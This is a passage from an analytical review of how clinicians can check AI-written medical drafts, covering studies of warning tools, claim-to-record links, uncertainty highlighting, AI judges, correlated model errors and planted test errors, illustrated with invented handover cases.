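The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 19.5% of the warnings fully and 57.3% partly, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Making someone acknowledge a warning therefore doesn't ensure that they act on it, even when the warning is good.

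Some clinicians who work alone still value the tool. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer who heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited AI Consult. A specialist confirmed the defect. This is one person's account, and the trial's results are a better guide to how often the tool changes patients' outcomes.

### One-line summaries

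Software can also shorten the text drastically. Emergency physicians often begin a note with a "one-liner", a single sentence giving the patient's age, relevant history and main complaint.

In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write these sentences for 99 emergency visits in San Francisco, using notes from each patient's last hospital stay. The notes available for each patient averaged 5,598 words, about 23 minutes of reading. Twenty-one emergency physicians then compared the AI's sentence with the treating physician's, without knowing which was which.

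Reviewers rated the AI's sentences higher on average than the physicians' for accuracy (4.18 vs. 3.40 out of 5), completeness (3.69 vs. 3.25) and usefulness (3.88 vs. 3.21). They preferred the AI's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, and had no preference in 11, but chance could explain the difference between 50 and 38.

The comparison also favoured the AI because the reviewers had only the old notes, while the treating physicians had talked to the patient. If a physician wrote down something true that the patient had said at the bedside, it could look like an invention. Golchini and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper limit on the AI's advantage. Only one reviewer rated each case, and nobody tested whether the sentences led to better decisions.

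The AI scored lowest on completeness, as expected when one sentence replaces thousands of words. In one case, one of the two sentences omitted that a patient with a known blood clot wasn't taking a blood thinner, and the other omitted a different useful detail. In another case, both sentences included a clot in a brain vein that the final scan had not confirmed.

Early versions also confused past and present, for example by presenting a long-standing condition as a new complaint. Showing the model three similar examples reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. They are especially risky in a short text, because the dates that would expose them are often cut first.

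### The case against brevity

A short text gives the reader fewer chances to notice that something is missing. Suppose the night doctor's two-page draft leaves out the lung nodule but mentions that the man had a scan on the second day. She might wonder what the scan showed. If a half-page version leaves out the scan as well, she has no reason to ask about it.

Ranking has a similar problem, because it can draw attention away from errors that the software failed to flag. Six of the 18 participants in the U-Lens experiment worried that the tool broke up their reading or weakened their grasp of the whole text. One said that if the tool hadn't marked a sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another said he put extra effort into checking the unmarked text when he wasn't in a hurry, but the night doctor doesn't have time for that. The British mammogram experiment suggests that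 the effect on unflagged errors can be large. AI prompts made readers miss more of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag.

Suppose a reviewer who reads a whole draft catches 50% of its errors. With a ranked list, she catches 90% of the errors on the list but doesn't read anything else. If the software lists 80% of the errors, she catches 72%, so the list helps. If it lists only 40%, she catches 36% and would be better off without it. The software has to list about 56% of the errors for her to catch as many as she would by reading the whole draft. Even above that point, the list could do harm if it misses the serious errors.

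Errors were common even when AI Consult showed a green tick. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits where the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those where its last verdict on the treatment was green. The error rates were much higher after red verdicts (46.2% and 68.1%). For the choice of tests, however, physicians found errors in roughly 30% of visits whatever the colour.

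### Fixed fields and detail on request

One way to expose hidden omissions is to give critical items fixed fields that appear even when empty. A discharge summary could always have fields for allergies, changed medicines, pending results, and unexpected findings that need follow-up. If the draft has nothing under "unexpected findings", the night doctor can see the gap and check the scan reports for any that were left out.

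This works only if the software leaves the field empty when it has found nothing. If it writes "none" instead, it fabricates a reassuring answer from missing information. The form should therefore distinguish "the chart records that there are none" from "the chart doesn't mention any". Fixed fields also can't cover everything, and a form with 40 of them would be another long document.

Another option is to show less at first and keep the rest available. In interviews before building U-Lens, Mei and colleagues found that people wanted to see the most doubtful parts first and open more detail when needed. The night doctor could then expand "chest X-ray in six weeks" to see the reason for it. But she will open only what she already suspects, so detail on request helps her check a doubtful statement more than it helps her notice a missing fact.

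A reader who is given a ranking can still read the whole text. The night doctor has time to read her summary once and then make some checks in the recommended order, so she would have some chance of noticing an unflagged error. Mei and colleagues recommend letting users switch between focused checking and a full review, and telling them what the system has not checked.

### A handover before and after

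Suppose the emergency department sends the night doctor this AI-written handover for her next patient (the case is invented):

> This is a 68-year-old woman with a history of hypertension, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis and a hysterectomy. She lives with her husband and came in by ambulance this evening after two days of fever, poor appetite and back pain. On arrival she was alert and comfortable, with a temperature of 38.6 °C, a heart rate of 112 and a blood pressure of 98/60, which improved after a litre of fluid. Urine testing suggested an infection, and her kidney function was slightly worse than before. She received gentamicin in the emergency department and should continue on antibiotics. The laboratory has her blood cultures. Her usual medicines are metformin, ramipril and ibuprofen as required, and she should continue these on the ward. She understands and is happy with the plan.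 The ward team should review her overnight and repeat her blood tests in the morning.

The most dangerous instruction comes more than 100 words in and sounds routine. Ibuprofen, ramipril and gentamicin can all make failing kidneys worse, and metformin can build up in the body when the kidneys work poorly. The handover also doesn't mention allergies, although she is about to have more antibiotics.

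An ordered version could look like this:

Check first

1. Allergies: not stated. Ask her before she has more antibiotics.
2. Ramipril, ibuprofen, metformin: the draft continues all three, but her kidney function is worse and her blood pressure was 98/60. Confirm before the next dose.
3. Gentamicin in the emergency department: dose and time not stated. Open the drug chart.
4. Blood pressure after fluid: not stated. Measure on arrival.

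Then

5. Problem: probable urine infection, temperature 38.6 °C, heart rate 112.
6. Results to come: blood cultures.
7. To do: review overnight, repeat blood tests in the morning.
8. More: history, symptoms, home situation (click to open).

The new version saves only about 15 seconds of reading. Its main advantage is that the doctor sees the three medicines and the missing allergy information first, so she would still see them if her pager went off after the second line.

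It has also moved the back pain behind a click. Back pain fits a kidney infection, but in a 68-year-old with low blood pressure it can also mean a leaking aorta, which needs a surgeon at once. A doctor who read only the list would have less reason to suspect a leak, so the tool should probably show the symptoms too, which would add nine words.

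## How can each statement be made quick to check?

The most promising method is to link each statement to the passage in the source record it is based on. In a small study of medical notes, these links helped readers spot errors far more often and answer faster. Software can also split a draft into single claims, which makes the links more precise. It can also mark words that may be wrong, but this has had mixed results. All three methods help a reviewer check whether a statement matches the record, but they help much less in judging whether it is right for the patient.

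In the earlier ten-minute example, the night doctor had time to check only 26 of her summary's 60 claims, at 15 seconds each. If each check took six seconds, she could check all 60.

People may also be more willing to check a statement if checking it is quick. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) studied people who completed tasks with an AI's advice. When a task was hard to do without the AI's explanation, people who saw the explanation used it and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the advice. When the explanation itself was hard to understand, they used it less and accepted more wrong answers. A bonus for good work also reduced overreliance. The paper concludes that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, which fits the earlier rule for when a check is worth making.

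*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose the draft explained that the man takes 50 mg of a blood-pressure drug "because his readings were high". This sounds reasonable but doesn't help the night doctor check the dose, whereas a link to the medication list would. Fok and Weld also think that most tasks can't be verified easily, whatever the explanation.

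### Splitting a draft into claims

A sentence can be partly right, so the software usually first has a language model list the separate claims in it. *AegisVox* (2026), a study of privacy in recorded speech, treats a clinical claim as a single fact that someone could verify, together with any words that qualify it. If a patient says he has no penicillin allergy, for example, the "no" is part of the claim. The study used a model to extract 25,778 such claims from the transcripts of 390 recordings, about 66 per recording.

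To spare the reader a long list, the software can leave the draft as it is and highlight each claim separately, or list a sentence's claims only when she clicks on it.

There is little direct evidence that splitting helps people find errors. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), people who analysed data with an AI rated the result easier to verify when the software broke the work into steps. But people can find a task easier without making fewer mistakes.

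Splitting a sentence into separate claims fails if a claim loses words that its meaning depends on, as when "denies a penicillin allergy" becomes "penicillin allergy". Causes are also easy to lose. "The new tablet made him dizzy" might become "he takes a new tablet" and "he felt dizzy". Both are true, but the false claim that the tablet caused the dizziness is no longer on the list to be checked.

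A list of the draft's claims also can't include a fact that the draft leaves out. In their study of AI judges, Fox and colleagues use an invented note in which every claim has a matching passage in the transcript. The note doesn't mention that the doctor told the patient to continue his blood-pressure medicine. Fox and colleagues treat the note as acceptable, and the omission is probably harmless because the note describes good control on the current medicine. But the links to the transcript would look just as complete if the doctor had told him to stop the medicine and the note had left that out.

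### Linking claims to the record

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested provenance links on medical notes. GPT-4 summarised each note, split the summary into claims and matched each claim with a passage in the note. Readers saw the summary and the note side by side, and hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage.

Twenty people, most of them patients, answered questions about notes they had not seen. Some of the summaries contained real GPT-4 fabrications, and participants could answer questions about these correctly only if they noticed that the summary disagreed with the note. They got 70% of these questions right with the links and 12.5% without them. They also answered faster with the links, taking 1.8 minutes on average instead of 2.9. When the summaries had no errors, participants got 90% right with the links and 75% without, a difference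 that could have been due to chance.

Without the links, participants were wrong seven times out of eight but apparently no less confident than with them. A reviewer therefore can't rely on how confident she feels to decide when to open the chart.

If links saved the night doctor the same share of her time, a 15-second check would take about nine seconds, and she could check about 43 of the 60 claims instead of 26. This may be too optimistic, because the questions led participants to the part of the summary that was wrong, whereas she has to find it herself. The notes were also only about 300 words long, while she has four days of chart entries.

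The links can also work in the other direction. In Kambhamettu's design, a reader could hold down a key to highlight every passage in the note that the summary covered. If the night doctor did this in her chart, the radiologist's advice about the lung nodule would stay unhighlighted, and she might ask why. But a good summary leaves out most of a chart, so a lot of unimportant text would be unhighlighted too. The study didn't test whether this feature helps people find omissions.

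*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later study, showed readers the passages that contradict a claim as well as those that support it. This could matter a great deal in a hospital chart. In the earlier example of a diagnosis that changed from pneumonia to heart failure, a link to the first day's entry would still support "pneumonia", while a link to the later entry would contradict it.

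Fifteen students reviewed claims in AI-written answers to scientific questions, once with this tool and once with a chatbot that could search the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool the students had used scored the rewritten claims an average of 4.00 with the new tool and 2.87 with the chatbot. Students also remembered more of the evidence with the new tool, though the researchers acknowledge that their memory test favoured it.

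However, each student had ten minutes for a single claim, as long as the night doctor has for her whole summary. The researchers also prepared some of the links by hand, and their software was too slow for everyday use. No published study seems to have tested such links with clinicians who review AI-written notes under time pressure.

### How large should a linked passage be?

A link to a whole document saves little time, because the reader still has to search it. *MAPLE* (2026), a collection of linked summaries of medical trials, argues for linking to the exact phrase that the reader's eye "must land on", such as a dose. The reader could then check the claim at a glance.

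But a short passage can lose its context. Suppose a ward-round entry reads "Started ramipril yesterday. Dizzy since. Halve it." A link to "Halve it" alone doesn't show which drug the team meant. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found that AI-written citations supported their statements worst when the model had to cite single sentences, and best when it cited paragraphs. The best size typically scored about 40% higher than single sentences. The study didn't measure how fast people read the citations.

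These findings are compatible if the software opens the paragraph and highlights the key phrase inside it. *LAQuer* (2025) instead lets the reader select any part of the text, from a word to several sentences, and have the software look for its source. This suits a reader who already doubts something, but it won't alert her to an error she hasn't noticed.

### Links that don't support the claim

In Kambhamettu's 2024 study, doctors judged 129 of 159 links completely correct. Another 18 differed slightly in meaning from the source, and 12 were wrong. The doctors typically took 10 to 25 minutes to check a 150-word summary and its links and suggest corrections. No hospital could spend that long on every note, so the links have to be good enough to use without this check.

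Newer models quote accurately but often quote too little to fully support their claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 clinical questions. The models were given the relevant sections of four American medical guidelines and asked to support every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 provided a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For the best models, the quotations fully supported 72% to 78% of claims.

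Most of the other quotations supported part of the claim. For example, a quotation might show that a guideline recommends a drug but not that it recommends the dose in the answer. When Zhang and colleagues had software search the same guideline sections again, the share of fully supported claims for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. The evidence was usually in those sections, but the model had left some of it out of its quotations. An AI judge decided what counted as full support, so the exact percentages depend partly on how strict it was.

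Software can easily check that a quotation is genuine by comparing it with the source letter by letter. It is much harder to check that the quotation is enough to support the statement. Zhang and colleagues warn that readers often treat a citation as proof, so a genuine but incomplete quotation may be more dangerous than an obviously broken link. If the night doctor sees a link beside every statement, she may feel that someone has already checked them all.

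Links also don't show her where to start checking. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) criticizes ChatGPT and NotebookLM for attaching citations without showing which statements are most likely to be wrong. One simple remedy is to make missing links conspicuous. If the software finds no source for "no known drug allergies", it should leave the phrase visibly unlinked instead of linking it to the nearest mention of a drug.

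A designer could also show how the source supports a claim. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) argues that readers need to know more than whether a statement has support. Labels might show the night doctor that the chart states the dose, but that the software inferred the cause of the dizziness. If the labels are right, she would then know that the cause needs her judgement.

### Marking doubtful words

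An uncertainty mark is a highlight, score or phrase that shows which part of a draft may be unreliable. The simplest kind uses the probabilities that a language model calculates for each small piece of text it writes, often a word or part of a word. Software can highlight the pieces with a low probability.

Software that marks low-probability words may mark a word only because there were many good ways to continue. In "he felt better by the third day", the model could equally have written "improved" or "well", so the software might mark "better" even though it is true. "No known drug allergies" is a more dangerous statement if nobody asked about allergies, but the phrase is so common that the model may give every word a high probability, and the software would then leave it unmarked.

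*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem in computer code. Thirty programmers at a technology company each corrected three faulty AI-written programs, with up to ten minutes per program. One program had no marks, one had low-probability code marked, and one had the code that programmers were likely to change marked.

| Average result | No marks | Low-probability marks | Likely-edit marks |
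|---|---|---|---|
| Time per program | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of marks (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The low-probability marks gave no benefit. They often fell on correct code and missed obvious errors, such as a wrong function name. One programmer recalled a mark on every second or third line and said "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". The likely-edit marks made programmers faster than the low-probability marks did, but the differences in tests passed could have been due to chance.

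The likely-edit marks also had an unrealistic advantage. The researchers had six other programmers correct each program, then marked whatever at least four of them had changed. This is close to giving participants the answers, and nobody could make marks this way for a new discharge summary.

A hospital could instead train software on its clinicians' past edits. But clinicians make many edits for style, so the software might learn to mark clumsy sentences. It would also learn little about the errors clinicians usually miss. If they rarely correct "bowel sounds normal", the software would have few examples to learn from.

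Even with good marks, people can miss an error. In one program, the likely-edit marks pointed to an unwanted zero. Deleting it made the program pass its tests, but the program still failed in a special case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with these marks left that error in, as did five of the 21 without them. The three with the marks finished sooner on average, which may mean that they trusted the marks too much, but three people are far too few to tell.

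Some programmers didn't know what to do about a mark, because it didn't show whether to delete the code, change it or add something. Newer tools such as U-Lens add an explanation.

Marks on correct claims are hard to avoid when errors are rare. Suppose a draft has 60 claims, one of which is wrong, and the software marks 80% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones. On average, it marks about six correct claims per draft, and only one mark in eight is on a real error. A stricter setting might mark 40% of wrong claims and 2% of correct ones. One mark in four would then be on a real error, but the software would miss most errors.

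Reviewers may also believe marks too readily. When Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes, a physician on their team judged 30 possible errors that AI reviewers had examined. The physician accepted 29 as errors, including all nine that the AI reviewers had rejected, without knowing which those were. Nearly all 30 may have been real errors, but Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may simply accept what someone asks them to check. A doctor who accepts a false alarm will change a correct statement into a wrong one.

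### From overview to detail

A screen with a link and perhaps a mark on every claim can become as tiring as the draft itself, so some designers show the evidence in stages. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, built for food scientists. The system answers questions using a database of relationships between foods, chemicals and diseases that software extracted from scientific papers.

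The user first sees a short summary of the evidence and must tick a box confirming that she has reviewed it before the answer appears. Beside it, a diagram shows foods and chemicals in broad groups. She can open a group to see individual relationships, and open a relationship to read the sentence it is based on. She can also correct a mistake in the search and ask for a new answer.

Lee and colleagues had six food scientists use the system. One of them doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow substance in turmeric, and opened its source, which described an experiment where researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries. The link helped the scientist catch the error, but only because they knew enough to find the claim odd.

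When the evidence appeared before the answer, one participant found the order confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. Lee and colleagues also point out that an AI writes the opening summary, so the AI could leave something out and steer the user away from it.

VArify's designers admit that the effect on effort "remains unresolved". They didn't measure time or workload, so the stages may reduce the work of checking or only move it elsewhere. They designed VArify for unhurried research, and a doctor with ten minutes might never get past the summary. VArify also gives no sign that a fact is missing if the search didn't find it and the user doesn't already know it. The lung nodule would be such a fact for the night doctor if the software had overlooked the scan report.

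### Source, support and conclusion

To rely on a statement, a reviewer has to know whether its source exists, whether the source says what the statement claims, and whether the conclusion follows for this patient. Ashoo makes a similar division. He considers it straightforward to follow a citation and read the passage, but says it takes much longer to judge how well the evidence has been interpreted. He asks "who has the time" to decide whether the overall conclusion suits the patient.

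A link shows almost at once whether a source exists, but a real source may not support the claim. *Med-V1* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered medical questions and cited articles by their number in PubMed, a database of medical research. Of the citations that led to a real article, 96.3% from GPT-4o and 85.7% from GPT-5 didn't support the claim. The models probably produced plausible numbers that belonged to other papers. A reader who only confirmed that the articles existed would have accepted nearly all of these citations.

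Links also help if they open at the relevant passage, because the reader can then see when an article is about something else.

References help much less with checking the conclusion. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 159 of 203 orthopaedic exam questions correctly. The researchers checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and 44 of the correct ones. They found invented or misrepresented references in half of the wrong answers and 15.9% of the correct ones they checked. The other 22 wrong answers had accurate references, so a reader who followed every link would have found nothing wrong.

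Answers with accurate references were still more likely to be correct. If the 44 correct answers were typical, about 14% of answers with accurate references were wrong, compared with 22% of answers overall. Checking the references therefore reduced the risk of accepting a wrong answer by about a third.

A conclusion can also be right when the source doesn't support the reasons given for it. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether the methods of 97 medical trials could have biased their results. On a two-way classification, the models agreed with human experts 90% to 98% of the time, but a second AI check found support in the trial reports for only 60% to 65% of the models' statements.

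Ashoo cites this result as a sign of how much checking such answers need, but it concerns published trials, not patients. The second check covered only the five passages that a keyword search ranked highest, so it may have missed support elsewhere in the report. The study is better evidence that support and correctness can differ than of how often they differ in clinical drafts.

### A change of medicine, step by step

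Suppose the night doctor has another summary to sign, for a man with heart failure. It contains this sentence about furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid (the case is invented):

> On day 3 the team halved his furosemide from 80 mg to 40 mg a day because his kidney function had worsened, and he should stay on 40 mg at home.

The software splits the sentence into four claims and links each one to the chart.

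| Claim | Linked passage | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| He took 80 mg a day before admission | Admission list: "furosemide 80 mg daily" | Yes |
| The team halved the dose to 40 mg on day 3 | Drug chart, day 3: "furosemide 80 mg" crossed out, "40 mg daily" added | Yes |
| They did so because his kidney function had worsened | Blood test, day 3: kidney function worse than on day 2 | Partly |
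| He should stay on 40 mg at home | Ward round, day 3: "BP low, dizzy. Halve furosemide for now, review before discharge" | No |

The blood test shows that his kidney function had worsened, but not that this was why the dose was lowered. The ward-round entry gives low blood pressure as the reason and shows that the team meant the lower dose to be temporary.

Marks based on the model's probabilities might not have helped. The software might have marked "halved", which is correct, because the model could have written "reduced" instead. It might have left the false explanation unmarked, because worse kidney function is a common reason to cut the dose.

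The night doctor now knows that the draft is wrong, but not which dose the patient should take. Nobody has recorded the review that the team planned. None of the claims links to the nurses' weight chart, which shows that he has gained 3 kg since day 3. This suggests that fluid is building up again and that 40 mg may be too little, but his blood pressure could fall if he goes back to 80 mg. The doctor needs to examine him, look at his latest blood pressure and kidney tests, and perhaps wake a consultant.

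Suppose she needs a minute to find each of the four passages by hand, but only ten seconds to open a link to it. The links then cut four minutes to 40 seconds. If deciding on the dose takes ten minutes either way, the total falls only from 14 minutes to just under 11. If she can't settle the dose tonight, she can correct the reason and tell the family doctor that the dose still needs a review, provided the patient is safe to go home before the review.

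## What helps besides the layout of the text?

Some remedies change how the reviewer works, and others add another check. The best-tested one is to make people think before they see an AI's answer. In an online experiment, this made them follow wrong answers less often but didn't make them more accurate overall. Software can compare a draft with the chart, but its results match clinicians' judgments least well on the errors themselves. Researchers have hardly studied the simplest remedies, such as leaving a summary for the day team to sign.

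### Forming a view first

A reader who has already decided what a draft should contain is more likely to notice when it contains something else. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think first. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but in a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. In some versions, the suggestion appeared at once. In the others, participants had to do something before seeing it, which was to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button, depending on the version.

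When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the versions that made them think first, they followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI found it in 49% of the same meals, so thinking first recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all the meals, however, participants found the right ingredient about equally often with both kinds of design (57% and 56%). These figures imply that when the AI was right, those who had to think first did slightly worse (roughly 67% compared with 72%). They seem to have rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones. If drafts are wrong much less often than this AI was, reviewers will have more chances to reject something correct than to catch an error.

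People also tended to like a design less if it protected them better. A hospital that lets its staff choose the design they like best may therefore end up with the least useful one. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, the clearest gains were among people who enjoy demanding thinking. If tiredness makes people less willing to think hard, these designs may help the night doctor less than they helped the participants.

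A trial found no clear advantage in having doctors answer before they saw an AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American clinicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, npj Digital Medicine, 2026). Some saw an analysis by a specially instructed GPT-4 before they answered. The others answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

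Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored an average of 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after revising. The average without AI was 75%. The three-point difference between the two orders could have been due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

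We can't learn much from this trial about catching errors, because the AI scored close to 90% on its own and doctors usually benefited from letting it influence them. Unlike the researchers in Pakistan, those running this trial didn't plant mistakes in the AI's analysis. Even so, in 8% of cases, clinicians who answered first scored lower on their final diagnosis and next steps after seeing the AI's analysis.

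Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, but only 3% when it hadn't. The AI had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a draft should therefore not tell it what she thinks beforehand.

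Before opening the AI's draft of a visit note, a doctor could write down the diagnosis, any changes to medicines and the follow-up plan. At 30 seconds a note, this would add ten minutes to a day with 20 notes. The night doctor has never met her patient, so she can't do this from memory, but she could spend two of her ten minutes on the medication list and the latest ward-round entry before she opens the summary. She would then have 25 mg in mind when she read "50 mg", but she still wouldn't know about the lung nodule. No published trial seems to have tested this routine with AI-written drafts.

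### Checking the draft with a second model

Before the doctor opens a draft, software can also compare it with the patient's chart. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits both the draft and the patient's notes into separate statements. For each statement in the draft, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts from the chart. A language model then labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts, and gives a reason.

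In one example, a draft gave worsening septic shock as the reason a patient needed a breathing tube. The nursing notes showed that the team had inserted the tube for a procedure, so the system marked the statement as unsupported. A hurried reader could easily miss this error, because the patient did have both septic shock and a breathing tube.

To test the system, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from hospital summaries for 100 patients. At its best, the system agreed with their final verdicts on 92.7% of the sentences in AI-written summaries, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the system, because the final verdicts came from a majority vote or a discussion and so contained fewer errors than any one clinician's labels.

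A checker can also have high overall agreement with a perfect reviewer and miss every error. If 95 of 100 statements are correct, approving all 100 gives 95% agreement. On statements that at least one clinician had labelled unsupported, the clinicians agreed with one another only about a third of the time. Selecting disputed statements makes this figure low by design, but the figure also shows how hard it is to establish which statements a checker should have flagged.

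A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the same weakness when it checked timelines of psychiatric patients' care in *CliniCIRCA* (2026). Its agreement with clinicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.986 for correct events but only 0.669 for errors, which were rare.

The results were worse in a radiology study from Moscow, *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026). AI models summarised the records of 30 patients for radiologists who would read their abdominal scans. Eighteen radiologists, working in groups of three, and six AI models then judged the 180 summaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judging models' agreement with the radiologists about fabrications ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. When only two sets of ratings are compared, unrelated ones can score about 0.5 on this measure, so some of the models may have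 done little better than guessing. Agreement about whether a summary was relevant reached 0.76.

One model approved a summary that described a patient as abusing alcohol, although the record mentioned only smoking. Another wrongly flagged a chest X-ray from April 2025 as missing from the record. Borisov and colleagues advise against using such models to look for fabrications. This advice may not apply to the strongest models, since they tested medium-sized ones that could run on two graphics cards.

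Results for an automated checker are more encouraging. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), two urologists flagged 32 of 163 AI-edited replies to patients as possibly fabricated or inaccurate. The checker had found at least one matching problem in 29 of them. But its precision was only moderate when people checked individual facts, so a doctor using it would also have had to deal with false alarms.

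Like links from the draft to the chart, these checkers start from what the draft contains, so they miss omissions. Fox and colleagues tested whether AI judges could find omissions if the prompt asked for them. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error and had judges with eight designs score both notes in each pair. The judges gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. With ties counted as half, guessing would give 50%.

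The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete notes. If 20 of 100 notes lacked an important fact, this version would flag about seven of those 20, miss the other 13, and wrongly flag about five complete notes. A stricter version flagged only 2.7% of the complete notes, but it also flagged only 24.6% of the notes with an omission. Both versions had trouble when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

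None of these studies gave the flags to clinicians and measured how many more errors they caught. For a tired doctor, every flag takes time, and a draft without flags may seem safe to sign unread. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) warns against letting the software correct the draft automatically instead, because a judge that lacks the relevant evidence can introduce errors as well as miss them, which can leave the text worse than the original.

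### Why two models may miss the same error

A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. In Chung's test, the same Llama model wrote and checked the AI summaries, with different instructions for each task. A model that misreads "BS" as bowel sounds when writing a draft may well do so again when checking it.

Checking the text with another company's model may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more among models from the same company, and also among the most accurate models, even when different companies had made them. One likely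 reason is that the models learn from much of the same text.

Taking the majority answer from many models doesn't solve this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

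Some of this overlap may come from questions with one tempting wrong answer, which might mislead people too. The models also had to answer from memory, whereas a model checking a draft has the chart. Two models may therefore share far fewer errors about a dose the chart states plainly than about shorthand they both have to interpret.

A hospital may not need a second model to check doses. An ordinary program can compare each dose in the draft with the medication list, and it won't make the same mistakes as the model. But it can only check facts that the record system stores in a fixed form, so it couldn't check a claim about why the patient felt dizzy.

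### Planted test errors

Airport security has a method for keeping screeners alert when real threats are rare. Software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags. Whether the screener reports the image or misses it, a message then explains that it was a test. The airport can measure how many of these threats each screener detects, and screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would.

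Some laboratory evidence suggests that this kind of practice helps. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people missed fewer rare targets when they had short practice periods with common targets and immediate feedback. The practice seems to have made people more willing to report a target rather than better at telling targets from harmless objects, so it may also cause more false alarms.

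Axon, which sells body cameras to police forces, offers something similar in Draft One, its software for writing police reports. In *Reporting Live*, an interview about the software, the company describes an optional feature that puts obvious errors into a draft, which the officer has to remove before submitting the report. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties group, gives the example of a flying squirrel entering the scene. It also quotes Axon's chief executive, who said that police agencies' feedback on the feature was generally "not-great". According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, each agency's administrators configure the safeguards, so an agency that dislikes the feature may leave it off.

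A planted sentence about a flying squirrel only tests whether the officer has read the report. He can delete it without listening to the recording and still miss a false statement about who threw the first punch. To test whether a doctor checks her drafts against the chart, a hospital would have to plant a believable error, such as a wrong dose, but believable errors are also the most dangerous if they stay in the record.

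Suppose a hospital planted one such error in every 20 notes. At UC Davis Health's volume of 4,000 notes a week, that would be 200 planted errors, about the same as the number of notes that would contain a serious error anyway. If doctors missed half of the planted errors, 100 false statements would get past review every week.

The software would therefore have to track every planted error and prevent the note from being filed until they were all removed. That might still fail, because a doctor might copy the text into a letter first, or reword the sentence so that the software no longer detected the error. A nurse might also read the unsigned draft and act on the wrong dose.

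Practice drafts about invented patients would be safer because they never enter a real record, but they would take extra time, and doctors would know they were being tested. Software could also test doctors without planting errors. If an automated checker found an apparent error, the software could wait until the doctor tried to sign, record whether she had corrected it, and then show her the problem before filing the note. This would measure her catch rate only for errors the checker can find, and anyone who read the draft in the meantime would still see the error. No published study seems to have tested whether any of these methods helps reviewers of AI-written drafts catch more errors.

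### Organising the work

A hospital can also change when people review drafts, how many they review and whom they can ask. No published trial seems to have tested any of the following arrangements with AI-written drafts, so the evidence for them is indirect.

Reviewers can leave documents that aren't urgent until after they have slept. The night doctor's patient needs a correct list of his medicines when he goes home, but his family doctor won't read the full summary at 4 a.m. The night doctor could check the medicines, give the patient the list and leave the summary for the day team, who know him. One of them would remember the radiologist's call about the nodule.

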